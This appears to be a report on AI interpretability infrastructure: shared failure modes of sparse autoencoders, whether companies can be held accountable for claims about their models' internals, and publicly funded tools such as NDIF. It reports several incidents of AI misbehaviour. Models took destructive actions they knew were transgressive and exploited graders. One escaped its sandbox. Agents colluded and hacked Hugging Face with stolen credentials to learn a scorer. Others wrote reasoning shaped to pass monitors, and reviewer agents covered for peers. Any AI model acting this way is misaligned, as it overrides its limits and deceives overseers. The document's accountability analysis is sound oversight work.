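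All this is good evidence that leading groups can lose a lot of research time to the same mistake, but weaker evidence that they would all miss a dangerous model. Nobody has shown that every team missed a flaw because they all trusted SAEs. The groups also responded differently. OpenAI kept using SAEs while it tried sparse models, Anthropic worked on transcoders, and by 2026 some researchers had gone back to studying individual neurons. Transcoders aren't very different from SAEs, though, because they also depend on learning a sparse dictionary, and Smith and colleagues doubted that they would transform the field either.

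People can also carry assumptions from one group to another. Amodei's history of the field draws on time at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He names Chris Olah, who worked at all three, as one of the first people to try to understand neural networks systematically. In a field that small, researchers can easily pass on their blind spots along with their skills.

### Shared funders and suppliers

Groups that look separate may also depend on the same money. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, although Goodfire has many other investors. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which is funded by a coalition. According to AISI, the coalition had put together £27 million by February 2026, and the project's first round supports 60 projects. If the coalition lost interest, many of them could lose support at once. But the fund covers alignment research in general.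 This part of the argument is plausible but thinly supported, because no public figures show how much of the interpretability field shares a funder.

Shared suppliers are easier to find. Outside groups that use Google's or Alibaba's dictionaries, for example, would all inherit any error in them. Researchers can check for such errors by training their own dictionary, if they can afford to, or by comparing their results with those of a linear probe, which costs very little.

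### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows why common causes matter so much. Suppose five groups examine the same model for a dangerous flaw, and each has a probability of 0.2 of missing it. If their errors are independent, the probability that all five miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 0.03%, roughly once in 3,000 cases.

Now suppose that a tenth of each group's misses come from a cause that affects all five, such as a method that can't represent this kind of flaw. The common cause then occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and whenever it occurs, everyone misses the flaw. In the other 98% of cases the groups err independently. To keep each group's overall miss rate at 0.2, its miss rate in those cases has to be (0.2 − 0.02) / 0.98, or about 0.184. The probability that all five miss the flaw is therefore

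0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184⁵ ≈ 0.0202

That is about 2%, roughly 63 times the earlier figure, although no group has become worse at its job. Reliability engineers use this kind of calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup equipment such as pumps and generators.

| Groups examining the model | All miss it, if errors are independent | All miss it, if a tenth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
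| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

When some misses have a common cause, a second group helps greatly and a third helps quite a lot. After about five, extra groups make almost no difference, because the common cause accounts for nearly all of the remaining 2% chance that they all miss the flaw. Lowering that chance requires changing the groups themselves so that fewer misses have a common cause. If only a twentieth of them did, five groups would all miss the flaw about 1% of the time.

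The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In 2024, when many groups were working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), well over a tenth of their misses could have had a common cause. That share may be lower now. The model also assumes that a common cause affects every group, whereas in practice it would often affect only some. Having several groups also helps only if someone acts when one group finds a flaw and the other four don't.

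This example's biggest assumption is that all five groups can examine the same model. For a closed frontier model, only one group may have access to the activations, in which case the chance of a miss is 20%, however many good teams work elsewhere.

### Does competition already provide a backup?

Competing companies do give the field some redundancy. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed within weeks with a paper on GPT-4. The knowledge of how to train a large SAE survived when OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, because Anthropic had it, Google DeepMind had much of it, and Gao and colleagues released their code. Several rival companies would probably preserve techniques more reliably than one central institute.

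Gao and colleagues also improved on Anthropic's work, cutting the share of latents that never fired from about 65% in Anthropic's largest dictionary to 7% in theirs. A shared method therefore has advantages too, since the two companies would have found it much harder to compare results if they had worked on unrelated methods.

But OpenAI's work wasn't an independent check on the idea behind SAEs. Gao and colleagues started from a design that Anthropic's researchers had published in 2023 and changed how it selected the active latents. If sparse dictionaries leave out something important about a model, both companies could have missed it. Neither company examined the other's model. OpenAI published a viewer that let outsiders browse the GPT-4 latents, but training a different dictionary on GPT-4 still required the model's activations.

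Researchers in the field eventually found their own mistake, which is a point in favour of leaving things as they are. A team inside a large company tested a method it had spent a year on, got an embarrassing result and published it. This was possible partly because the team could compare the method with linear probes, which take little compute. Smith and colleagues think such probes could already provide inexpensive monitoring of frontier models. If simple tools do much of the useful work, the argument is weaker, because losing one large, expensive team matters less as long as somebody else has access to the activations.

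A single public facility could fail as well. It could lose its funding; the National Deep Inference Fabric, for example, was built with a single federal grant. If every university used the same facility, a bug in its software or a bad decision about which experiments to support could affect all of them. A public lab that hired from AI companies and used the same dictionaries would also share many of their blind spots.

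The case for a public alternative is therefore strongest where it would act differently from the companies. A public facility could keep funding reverse-engineering after two leading teams had cut back, or require a comparison with simple probes before funding another large dictionary. Neither would help much with a flaw in a closed model unless the developer let the facility's researchers examine the model.

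## The argument from accountability

The argument from accountability is that no company should be the only body able to check claims about its own model's internals. When a company holds the weights, runs the analysis and decides what to publish, outsiders have to take its word for the findings, even if its interpretability team makes no mistakes.

A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, so it has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the model is safe, even if its researchers are honest. It also chooses which findings to publish. Outsiders can't reproduce the results because they have no access to the model's activations. This makes the other two problems worse, since scientists normally catch bias and convenient omissions by repeating the work.

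### How interpretability enters a safety assessment

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document of around 200 pages that sets out the company's tests of the model and its view of the risks. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on white-box analyses. Part of that section covers monitoring activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

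According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of outside notes on the card, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", and researchers used gradients to estimate which latents affected the model's behaviour. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those where a relevant latent reached the 99th percentile of its activity. The system then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

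Two months later, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. Without that internal evidence, the actions could pass for carelessness. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, the June card also reports that in coding exercises with a high risk of cheating, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model actively exploited it. The model almost never put this awareness into words, and the awareness affected how it presented its work but not the code itself.

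The white-box work is also part of a larger argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case about misalignment in eight main claims. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Four claims support it. Three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the training that Anthropic actually used, and the other concerns the alignment assessment, Anthropic's investigation of how the model behaves and why.

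Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 presents the white-box analyses under the heading of how reliable that assessment is. They therefore serve largely as a check on the other tests, as the internal evidence did for Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic's case therefore rests partly on interpretability, though probably not mostly. In November, Anthropic conceded that the greater capabilities of Mythos 5.2 had weakened the claim based on the alignment assessment. But it said its conclusions had more support than they needed, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

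### What an outsider can rerun

An outsider can repeat some of the behavioural tests, at least roughly, because Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards. Anthropic also lets vetted organisations use Mythos itself. Outsiders can't repeat the white-box results, because they would need the activations, the SAE and the training transcripts, all of which Anthropic keeps private. Readers also can't check the labels on the SAE's latents, so they can't tell whether the one called "strategic manipulation" also fires on unrelated text such as chess commentary.

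OpenAI released more to outsiders in 2024. Besides their code and the GPT-4 viewer, Gao and colleagues released a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, an old model whose weights are public. They didn't release the GPT-4 SAE's weights.

An outsider can redo nearly all of the work on GPT-2 small. One test, which anyone with a modest GPU can rerun, used 61 classification tasks, such as telling positive text from negative. For each task, the researchers looked for the single latent that performed best, to see whether the SAE had found concepts they expected it to find.

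The GPT-4 viewer is useful because it lets people read passages that activate a latent, but those passages can mislead. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". Someone who reads only those passages may conclude that the latent means "stop". The mistake shows up only on text where "stop" appears and the latent doesn't fire, and testing the latent on new text requires GPT-4's activations. Releasing the SAE's weights wouldn't have solved this, because outsiders could have studied the directions in the dictionary but would have had no activations to run it on.

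The GPT-2 results give some indirect support to the GPT-4 results, since Gao and colleagues report similar patterns wherever they tried both models. But they also found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same accuracy, so success on GPT-2 small doesn't show how good the GPT-4 dictionary is.

| Finding | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| SAEs recover expected concepts in GPT-2 small | Rerun the tests, or train new SAEs |
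| What a latent in GPT-4 responds to | Read the passages in the viewer |
| Mythos 5 is aware that some of its actions are transgressive | Try to provoke similar actions, without seeing the activations |
| Hidden awareness of grading in Mythos 5's training | Nothing, because the episodes come from private training runs |

### A company judging its own model

The clearest recent example of a conflict of interest comes from outside interpretability. Under Anthropic's safety policy, a model that doubles the company's overall rate of AI research progress triggers further obligations. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed this threshold. thezvi points out that this judgment was based on an estimated speedup of 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the data 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more.

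A few days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a factor of about 1.9, possibly as high as 3, though for a later internal model. The day after the release, Anthropic updated its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The two statements can both be true. Anthropic's best estimate was below 2, and the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. thezvi, a harsh critic on this point, agreed with the card's decisions on biological risk and misalignment. Still, Anthropic decided a close call in its own favour and reached the stricter conclusion in a document for investors, where misstatements carry legal liability.

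The criticism was possible because Anthropic had published its numbers and METR had an estimate to compare them with. A finding about a closed model's activations usually has no second estimate. The August risk report and the Mythos 5.1 card both include a review by Claude, but Claude is hardly an independent reviewer, since Anthropic trained it.

### What the published figures leave out

Selective publication is harder to show, because the evidence for it is what was left unpublished. A complaint about the Mythos 5.2 card comes close to showing it. Anthropic ran the model through an automated audit, and an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect its behavior. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence linked this awareness to a concrete choice.

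Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

The direction matters because the same published figure can fit different rates of misbehaviour without awareness. Suppose the audit found misbehaviour in 2% of transcripts. If awareness suppressed all misbehaviour in the 43%, all of it came from the other 57%, and the rate without awareness would be 2 / 0.57, or about 3.5%. If instead all the misbehaviour came from the 43%, perhaps because the model took the scenario for a game, the rate without awareness would be zero.

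Even that range assumes that the two groups of transcripts are otherwise alike. Sonnet 4.5's measured rate was 0%, so this arithmetic would have given zero either way, but the rate rose to about 8% when Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested.

So Anthropic knows how to measure the effect, and Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes similar experiments the company ran on Mythos Preview. The estimate for Mythos 5.2 may be missing because Anthropic ran short of time, doubted the method or got an awkward result. Neither cheema nor anyone else outside the company can tell which.

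### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, and many of the tasks were impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

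OpenAI let outside researchers study what had happened. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, call this the only external investigation and stress how limited it was. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could address only seven questions, agreed with OpenAI beforehand. They couldn't query the main model, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

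METR's account confirms all of this and adds context, some of it favourable to OpenAI. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

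For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected with keyword searches. By the end they had about 1,300. To see what might be missing, they took 100 random messages and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. They could make this check on OpenAI because they had the raw data.

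The choice of questions was a more serious limit. Six of the seven resembled questions that METR had proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded the questions on which OpenAI had most to lose: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation were adequate.

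The investigators also couldn't run the research model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. OpenAI's technical report dates the lockdown of the weights to July 23, six days before the company agreed terms with METR. Locking down a model that had just attacked another company was sensible, but it meant that METR had to rely on what the agents did and wrote, and couldn't compare their written reasoning with the model's activations. Anthropic's interpretability team makes that kind of comparison when it investigates incidents involving Claude.

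OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove anything else that wasn't already public. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

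METR also admits two weaknesses that have little to do with the formal terms. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents often sided with the agents they were reviewing. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent description, and the reviewing agent did not explicitly call this deceptive. The researchers saw no outright lies but weren't confident they would have caught them.

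The other weakness is that METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting anyone in next time. They write that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Goyal and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call METR's investigation the only external one. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. But Hugging Face could see only what the agents did to its systems. METR conducted the only independent study of how the agents had reasoned and worked together, and it could do so because OpenAI agreed. According to Goyal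 and colleagues, the incident didn't trigger California's reporting law.

### Companies publish bad news

Companies can point out that they already publish results that count against them, as OpenAI did in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) based its story on the company's own admissions, including that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by agents in the same test on June 27 and that on-call staff had advised there was no need to stop it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also used the report, citing its disclosure that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

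OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but it would have struggled to keep the breach secret. Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents, and had already found the address of an OpenAI server while investigating. Findings about activations are easier to keep secret, because no outside victim has a copy of the logs.

Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence for the reply, since they include problems that outsiders could hardly have found. One is Mythos 5's awareness of its own transgressions. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions another, from the cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Anthropic had accidentally trained both models against their written reasoning, which may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor. In September, Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic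 harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

These disclosures make wholesale concealment unlikely, at least at Anthropic. Outsiders still can't tell how many awkward results stay unpublished, because they don't know the total. Disclosures also don't guard against honest error. Google DeepMind's researchers had believed in SAEs in good faith, and others could test the method because it also ran on open models.

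### Reputation and rivals

A company that misleads people about its models risks its reputation, and its competitors have reason to expose it. These pressures work reasonably well for claims about how models behave, which outsiders can test. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). After a release, anyone, including competitors, can try the public version. An outside partner caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to read files it shouldn't have been able to reach, and Anthropic reported the incident in the system card.

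Outside testing is still the smaller part of model evaluation. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and thezvi got the impression from METR's findings on Mythos 5.2 that METR hadn't been able to run many tests.

Reputation is a much weaker check on claims about internals. Critics such as cheema and thezvi can spot vague wording, missing estimates and conclusions that don't follow, but they can't discover that a latent has the wrong label. Rivals can't either, because they have no access to the activations, and those that keep their own models closed probably have little interest in opening everyone's internals to inspection. Reputation can also discourage scrutiny, since an evaluator known for being difficult may not be invited back. METR's worry about upsetting companies is an example.

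### Secrets

The strongest reply is that publication can expose information a company has good reason to protect. Goyal and colleagues list trade secrets and personal data among the reasons companies resist giving access. They note that people have used even ordinary query access to extract training data, work out characteristics of a model and train cheaper imitations of it. Publishing a frontier model's activations in bulk would presumably make some of this easier. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it removed some figures from METR's report, along with details of how it had trained and used the research model.

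This is a good argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against letting someone outside the company check, because a checker can see material that the public doesn't. METR, for example, read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, while the public got thirty quotations and a set of conclusions. A similar arrangement for activations would carry some risk of leaks, and evaluators embedded in a company would trade some independence for access, but someone other than the company would have examined the activations.

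Someone still has to decide what counts as secret, and OpenAI made that decision in the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. If they couldn't agree, METR's only public remedy was the statement at the top of its report, where it could say that OpenAI had removed something important but not what it was.

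## The case for public infrastructure built on open models

Anyone can download Llama 3.1 or DeepSeek R1, so nobody needs a company's permission to publish what they find inside them. Outsiders still need software, trained dictionaries and expensive hardware to study these models. The case for public infrastructure is that private funders will supply too little of this, so governments should help pay for it.

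### Why private funders may supply too little

Take a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that costs $300,000 to train and would be worth $20,000 to each of 50 research groups. The groups would gain $1 million between them, so the SAE is well worth training. But no group will spend $300,000 to gain $20,000, and each would rather wait for somebody else to pay. If C is the cost and bᵢ is the benefit to group i, the SAE is worth training when

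b₁ + b₂ + … + b₅₀ > C

but a group acting alone will train it only if its own bᵢ is greater than C.

A seller could charge each group $6,000 and break even. But some groups would gain less than $6,000 and wouldn't buy, even though another copy costs almost nothing. Findings are even harder to sell, because anyone who reads the paper has them.

Private funders can still supply some of this infrastructure. If the same SAE is worth $400,000 to the company that built the model, the company will train it without help and may well give it away. Google and Alibaba have both done something like this. So the shortage should be worst for work that doesn't benefit any single party much, such as repeating another group's experiment or maintaining software for outside users.

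The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* applies this reasoning to research with no immediate commercial return. *AI Forge* (2026), a report from DARPA, the US military's research agency, makes the same argument about AI for national security, but neither document measures the shortfall.

Cloud companies already sell GPU time by the hour, but without a subsidy a university group will buy too few hours, because it pays the full price and captures only part of the value of what it discovers.

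Sharing also saves a lot of money. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, most of the memory of a server with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. A group that runs a few short experiments a day would leave that server idle nearly all the time, so dozens of groups could share it. But this argument supports any shared service, including one run by a company. And if the service is free, people will ask for more time than is available, so the operator will have to ration it.

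### How the National Deep Inference Fabric works

David Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which runs on a cluster at the University of Illinois, is a public service of this kind.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the design and the reason for it, drawing on a review of 184 interpretability papers that noted the largest open model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, about 61% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. These figures show that a gap existed two years ago, but not why, since a small model is sometimes the right choice for an experiment.

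With NDIF, a researcher can experiment on a large model without holding a copy of it:

1. The researcher writes the experiment in Python using NNsight, a free software library. The researcher's own computer loads only an outline of the model, with the shapes of its parts but no weights.
2. NNsight doesn't run the code straight away. It records the operations as an "intervention graph", a file that lists which activations to read, what to compute from them and which ones to overwrite.
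3. NNsight sends the file to NDIF, where it joins a queue. The server has already loaded the model, across many GPUs if necessary.
4. The model processes the prompt. At each point named in the graph, the server carries out the researcher's operations, and the model continues with the altered numbers.
5. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example in the paper, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the unfinished sentence "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to 10. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth". This takes three lines of NNsight code, and a researcher who has tried it on a small model at home can send much the same code to a large one on NDIF.

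Formally, the model is a graph of values V and operations A, and the experiment is a smaller graph with its own values V′ and operations A′. "Getters" carry values from the model into the experiment, and "setters" carry results back:

getters ⊆ V × A′  setters ⊆ V′ × A

The combined graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can use the output of layer 5 to change layer 20, but can't do the reverse in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

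The graph also makes it safe for people to share a model. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, lets its researchers run any code on a large model. That code could disrupt somebody else's experiment, so each user needs a separate copy of the model. An NDIF request contains only recorded operations, and its changes to the model disappear when it ends. Users can still do a lot within those limits, including computing gradients and training probes. The paper includes sample code for training a linear probe on Llama 3.1 405B.

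Sending back only the chosen results saves a lot of network traffic. Llama 3.1 70B produces 8,192 activations per token at the output of each of its 80 layers, or about 1.3 megabytes per token in total. A test on 10,000 tokens would produce about 13 gigabytes, but the researcher may need only one score per prompt.

### Speed and capacity

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used activation patching to compare NDIF with an ordinary research cluster, where each user has to load the model first. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, copying an activation from a prompt about the Colosseum into a prompt about the Louvre makes Llama 3.1 8B output Rome as the Louvre's location.

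| Model | Loading, own cluster | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own cluster | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

One experiment on Llama 3.1 70B takes about 3 seconds on NDIF and about 46 on the cluster. The difference comes entirely from loading the model. The patching itself is slower on NDIF for every model in the table because the request has to travel over a network. Keeping Llama 3.1 70B loaded on a cluster saves about 0.38 seconds per run, which makes up for the loading time after about 114 runs. For OPT 66B, this takes about 27 runs. In a long session, the main benefit of NDIF is therefore that users don't need their own GPUs.

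The researchers also tested Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. Petals and NDIF were about equally fast when the user only wanted the model's final output, but NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer for editing and then back.

Having many users at once is a bigger problem than speed. In another test, 1 to 100 simulated users sent short requests to Llama 3.1 8B on a single GPU. The median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, and response times became less predictable. The server handled requests one at a time, though the team planned to combine several in a single run of the model.

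NDIF has few GPUs. Its *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one server with eight H200s and six servers that each have four A40s, an older and smaller type, for a total of 32 GPUs. Nexus, a newer publicly funded supercomputer at Georgia Tech, has 464.

In mid-2026, NDIF listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means users have to wait for them to load. The H200 server has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory, so it can't hold the two largest models at once. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also advertises OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the big models on offer are old for this field.

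The project counts more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight. That shows demand for the tools, but people can run NNsight on their own hardware, so the number of papers is a poor measure of how busy the shared service is.

NDIF is free, but it isn't open to everyone. NDIF's *The Fabric* requires researchers and students to have a US affiliation or a US collaborator to use the publicly funded GPUs. A student in Nairobi without a US collaborator can download NNsight but can't use the service. Those who qualify can run some experiments without coding through a web application called Workbench.

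The US National Science Foundation (NSF) had committed about $6.2 million of NDIF's $9 million grant by August 2025, according to HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The four-year grant averages $2.25 million a year and runs until April 2028. It pays for the software and for a training programme with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF lists a small team of five professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager.

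### Public dictionaries and who controls them

NDIF is designed for short experiments, some of which last a fraction of a second. Training an SAE usually takes activations from billions of tokens, which is why many outsiders rely on SAEs trained by others.

| Collection | Who trained it | Models covered | Who released the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 | Google |
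| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Google DeepMind | Every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | Google |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Alibaba | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | Alibaba |
| Llama Scope (2024) | A team led by Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta |
| Goodfire's Llama SAEs (2025) | Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Meta |

Gemma Scope 2 is the most complete of these collections. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer, including transcoders that span several layers, so outsiders can trace circuits without training anything themselves. The collection also has tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3, which researchers need to study refusals and jailbreaks. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, far more than a university group could normally handle.

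Researchers used the first Gemma Scope to study why models hallucinate, to uncover hidden information in models and to train safer models. This is some evidence for the public-good argument, because Google paid for the dictionaries once and other people used them for their own purposes.

Alibaba's collection has 14 sets of SAEs, which cover every layer of the seven models. In one case study, a Qwen3 model received a prompt in English and drifted into Chinese partway through its answer. The researchers ranked the latents by how strongly they fired, found one for Chinese text near the top, and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. An outsider can try the same thing with the published files. But *Qwen-Scope* used Alibaba's own training text to build the SAEs, so an outsider who suspects that a flaw comes from that text can't repeat the training to find out. For six of the seven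 models, the SAEs cover only the base version, before Alibaba trained it to follow instructions.

Many people first see these dictionaries on Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can look up a latent and read the passages that activate it. It hosts an interactive demonstration of Gemma Scope 2 that visitors can use without a GPU. Neuronpedia is independent of the big developers, but it depends on others for the models and dictionaries it displays.

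Google and Alibaba each controlled the release of both the model and the dictionaries. The Fudan team and Goodfire decided whether to release their own SAEs, but they could train them only because Meta had published the model's weights. Google DeepMind's team released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after announcing that SAE research was a lower priority, and nothing obliges it to release dictionaries for future models.

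### What advocates proposed

The best-known proposal comes from Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. The four authors work at Northeastern, Goodfire, Transluce and MIT, and they wrote it in March 2025 for the White House, which was preparing its AI Action Plan. They asked the US government to:

- provide sustained funding for NDIF and similar projects, and for research grants
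- set up a working group on interpretability standards at NIST, the federal standards agency
- have the NSF and the departments of energy and defence build computing resources reserved for interpretability.

Bau directs NDIF, and McGrath's company sells interpretability tools, so both had something to gain. They argued mainly from competition with China. They wrote that OpenAI's reasoning models were better than DeepSeek R1 at the time, but that researchers were studying R1 because OpenAI's models were closed. They compared American AI companies to AOL, which once controlled millions of people's access to the internet and then lost to companies that made the open web useful.

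The point about R1 was good in March 2025, but it's weaker now because OpenAI released open-weight reasoning models that August and NDIF hosts one of them. The AOL comparison was always weaker, since the companies that closed their models have kept growing. The proposal's more lasting idea may be its access standard, under which a developer could let outsiders run experiments on a closed model without giving them the weights.

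The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that the government name interpretability as a strategic priority in its national research plan and fund it through grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments (promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet). It also proposes research agreements under which agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups would work together to find and fix security weaknesses.

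The memo's third proposal is that federal agencies should prefer interpretable AI when they buy systems for high-stakes uses. This would give companies a commercial reason to do the research, which subsidies don't. But agencies would have to rank systems by how interpretable they are. Nobody knows how to do that yet, and according to the memo, defining such a ranking is currently difficult. Without a good measure, companies might compete to produce explanations that sound convincing.

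### What governments have funded since

The advocates have had most success with research funding. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. DARPA and the NSF developed it as AI Forge, with help from a centre at NIST. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and in June DARPA published a list of research challenges. According to the list, AI Forge will give university teams access to frontier-scale computing power and models.

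AI Forge projects are short and fairly small. Each lasts 12 months, and the first round capped budgets at $1.5 million, with cloud credits for computing provided on top, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. The rules favour public goods, since teams should publish their results under permissive open-source licences. But only US citizens and permanent residents can lead projects, and each university can submit only one proposal per round.

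In August 2026, AI Forge's site listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. By November, according to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, it showed challenges for a second round. Many institutions are clearly interested, but AI Forge hasn't yet shown any findings.

Some of the money will also go to work that isn't interpretability as this report uses the term. Of the five interpretability challenges in the first round, one is about tracing failures without access to a model's internals, and another is about judging AI systems that do science. In the second round, two of the nine challenges are on interpretability. DARPA's priorities are military. An explanation tool built for one kind of mission might not help everybody, though a finding about how a model tracks an operator's instructions would.

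AI Forge funds projects, but the advocates also wanted lasting infrastructure. New money for infrastructure has mostly gone to general computing. The National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that gives researchers computing time, data and models, has supported more than 600 teams since 2024, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. NDIF is one of the five projects the article highlights, and the other four concern crop pests, cancer treatment, the security of coding assistants and untying knots. The programme is meant to become permanent, and GovCIO's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reports that the NSF sought an organisation to run its operations centre.

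An interpretability group can apply for this computing time, but it has to compete with applicants from every other science that uses AI. It also has to load and run the models itself, which NDIF was built to do for researchers.

In May 2026 the US Department of Energy's Argonne laboratory launched a service that gives researchers in the national laboratories remote access to language models and scientific models, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). A service like this could become useful for interpretability if it let users read and change the models' activations, but if it returns only answers, it's no better for this purpose than a commercial chatbot.

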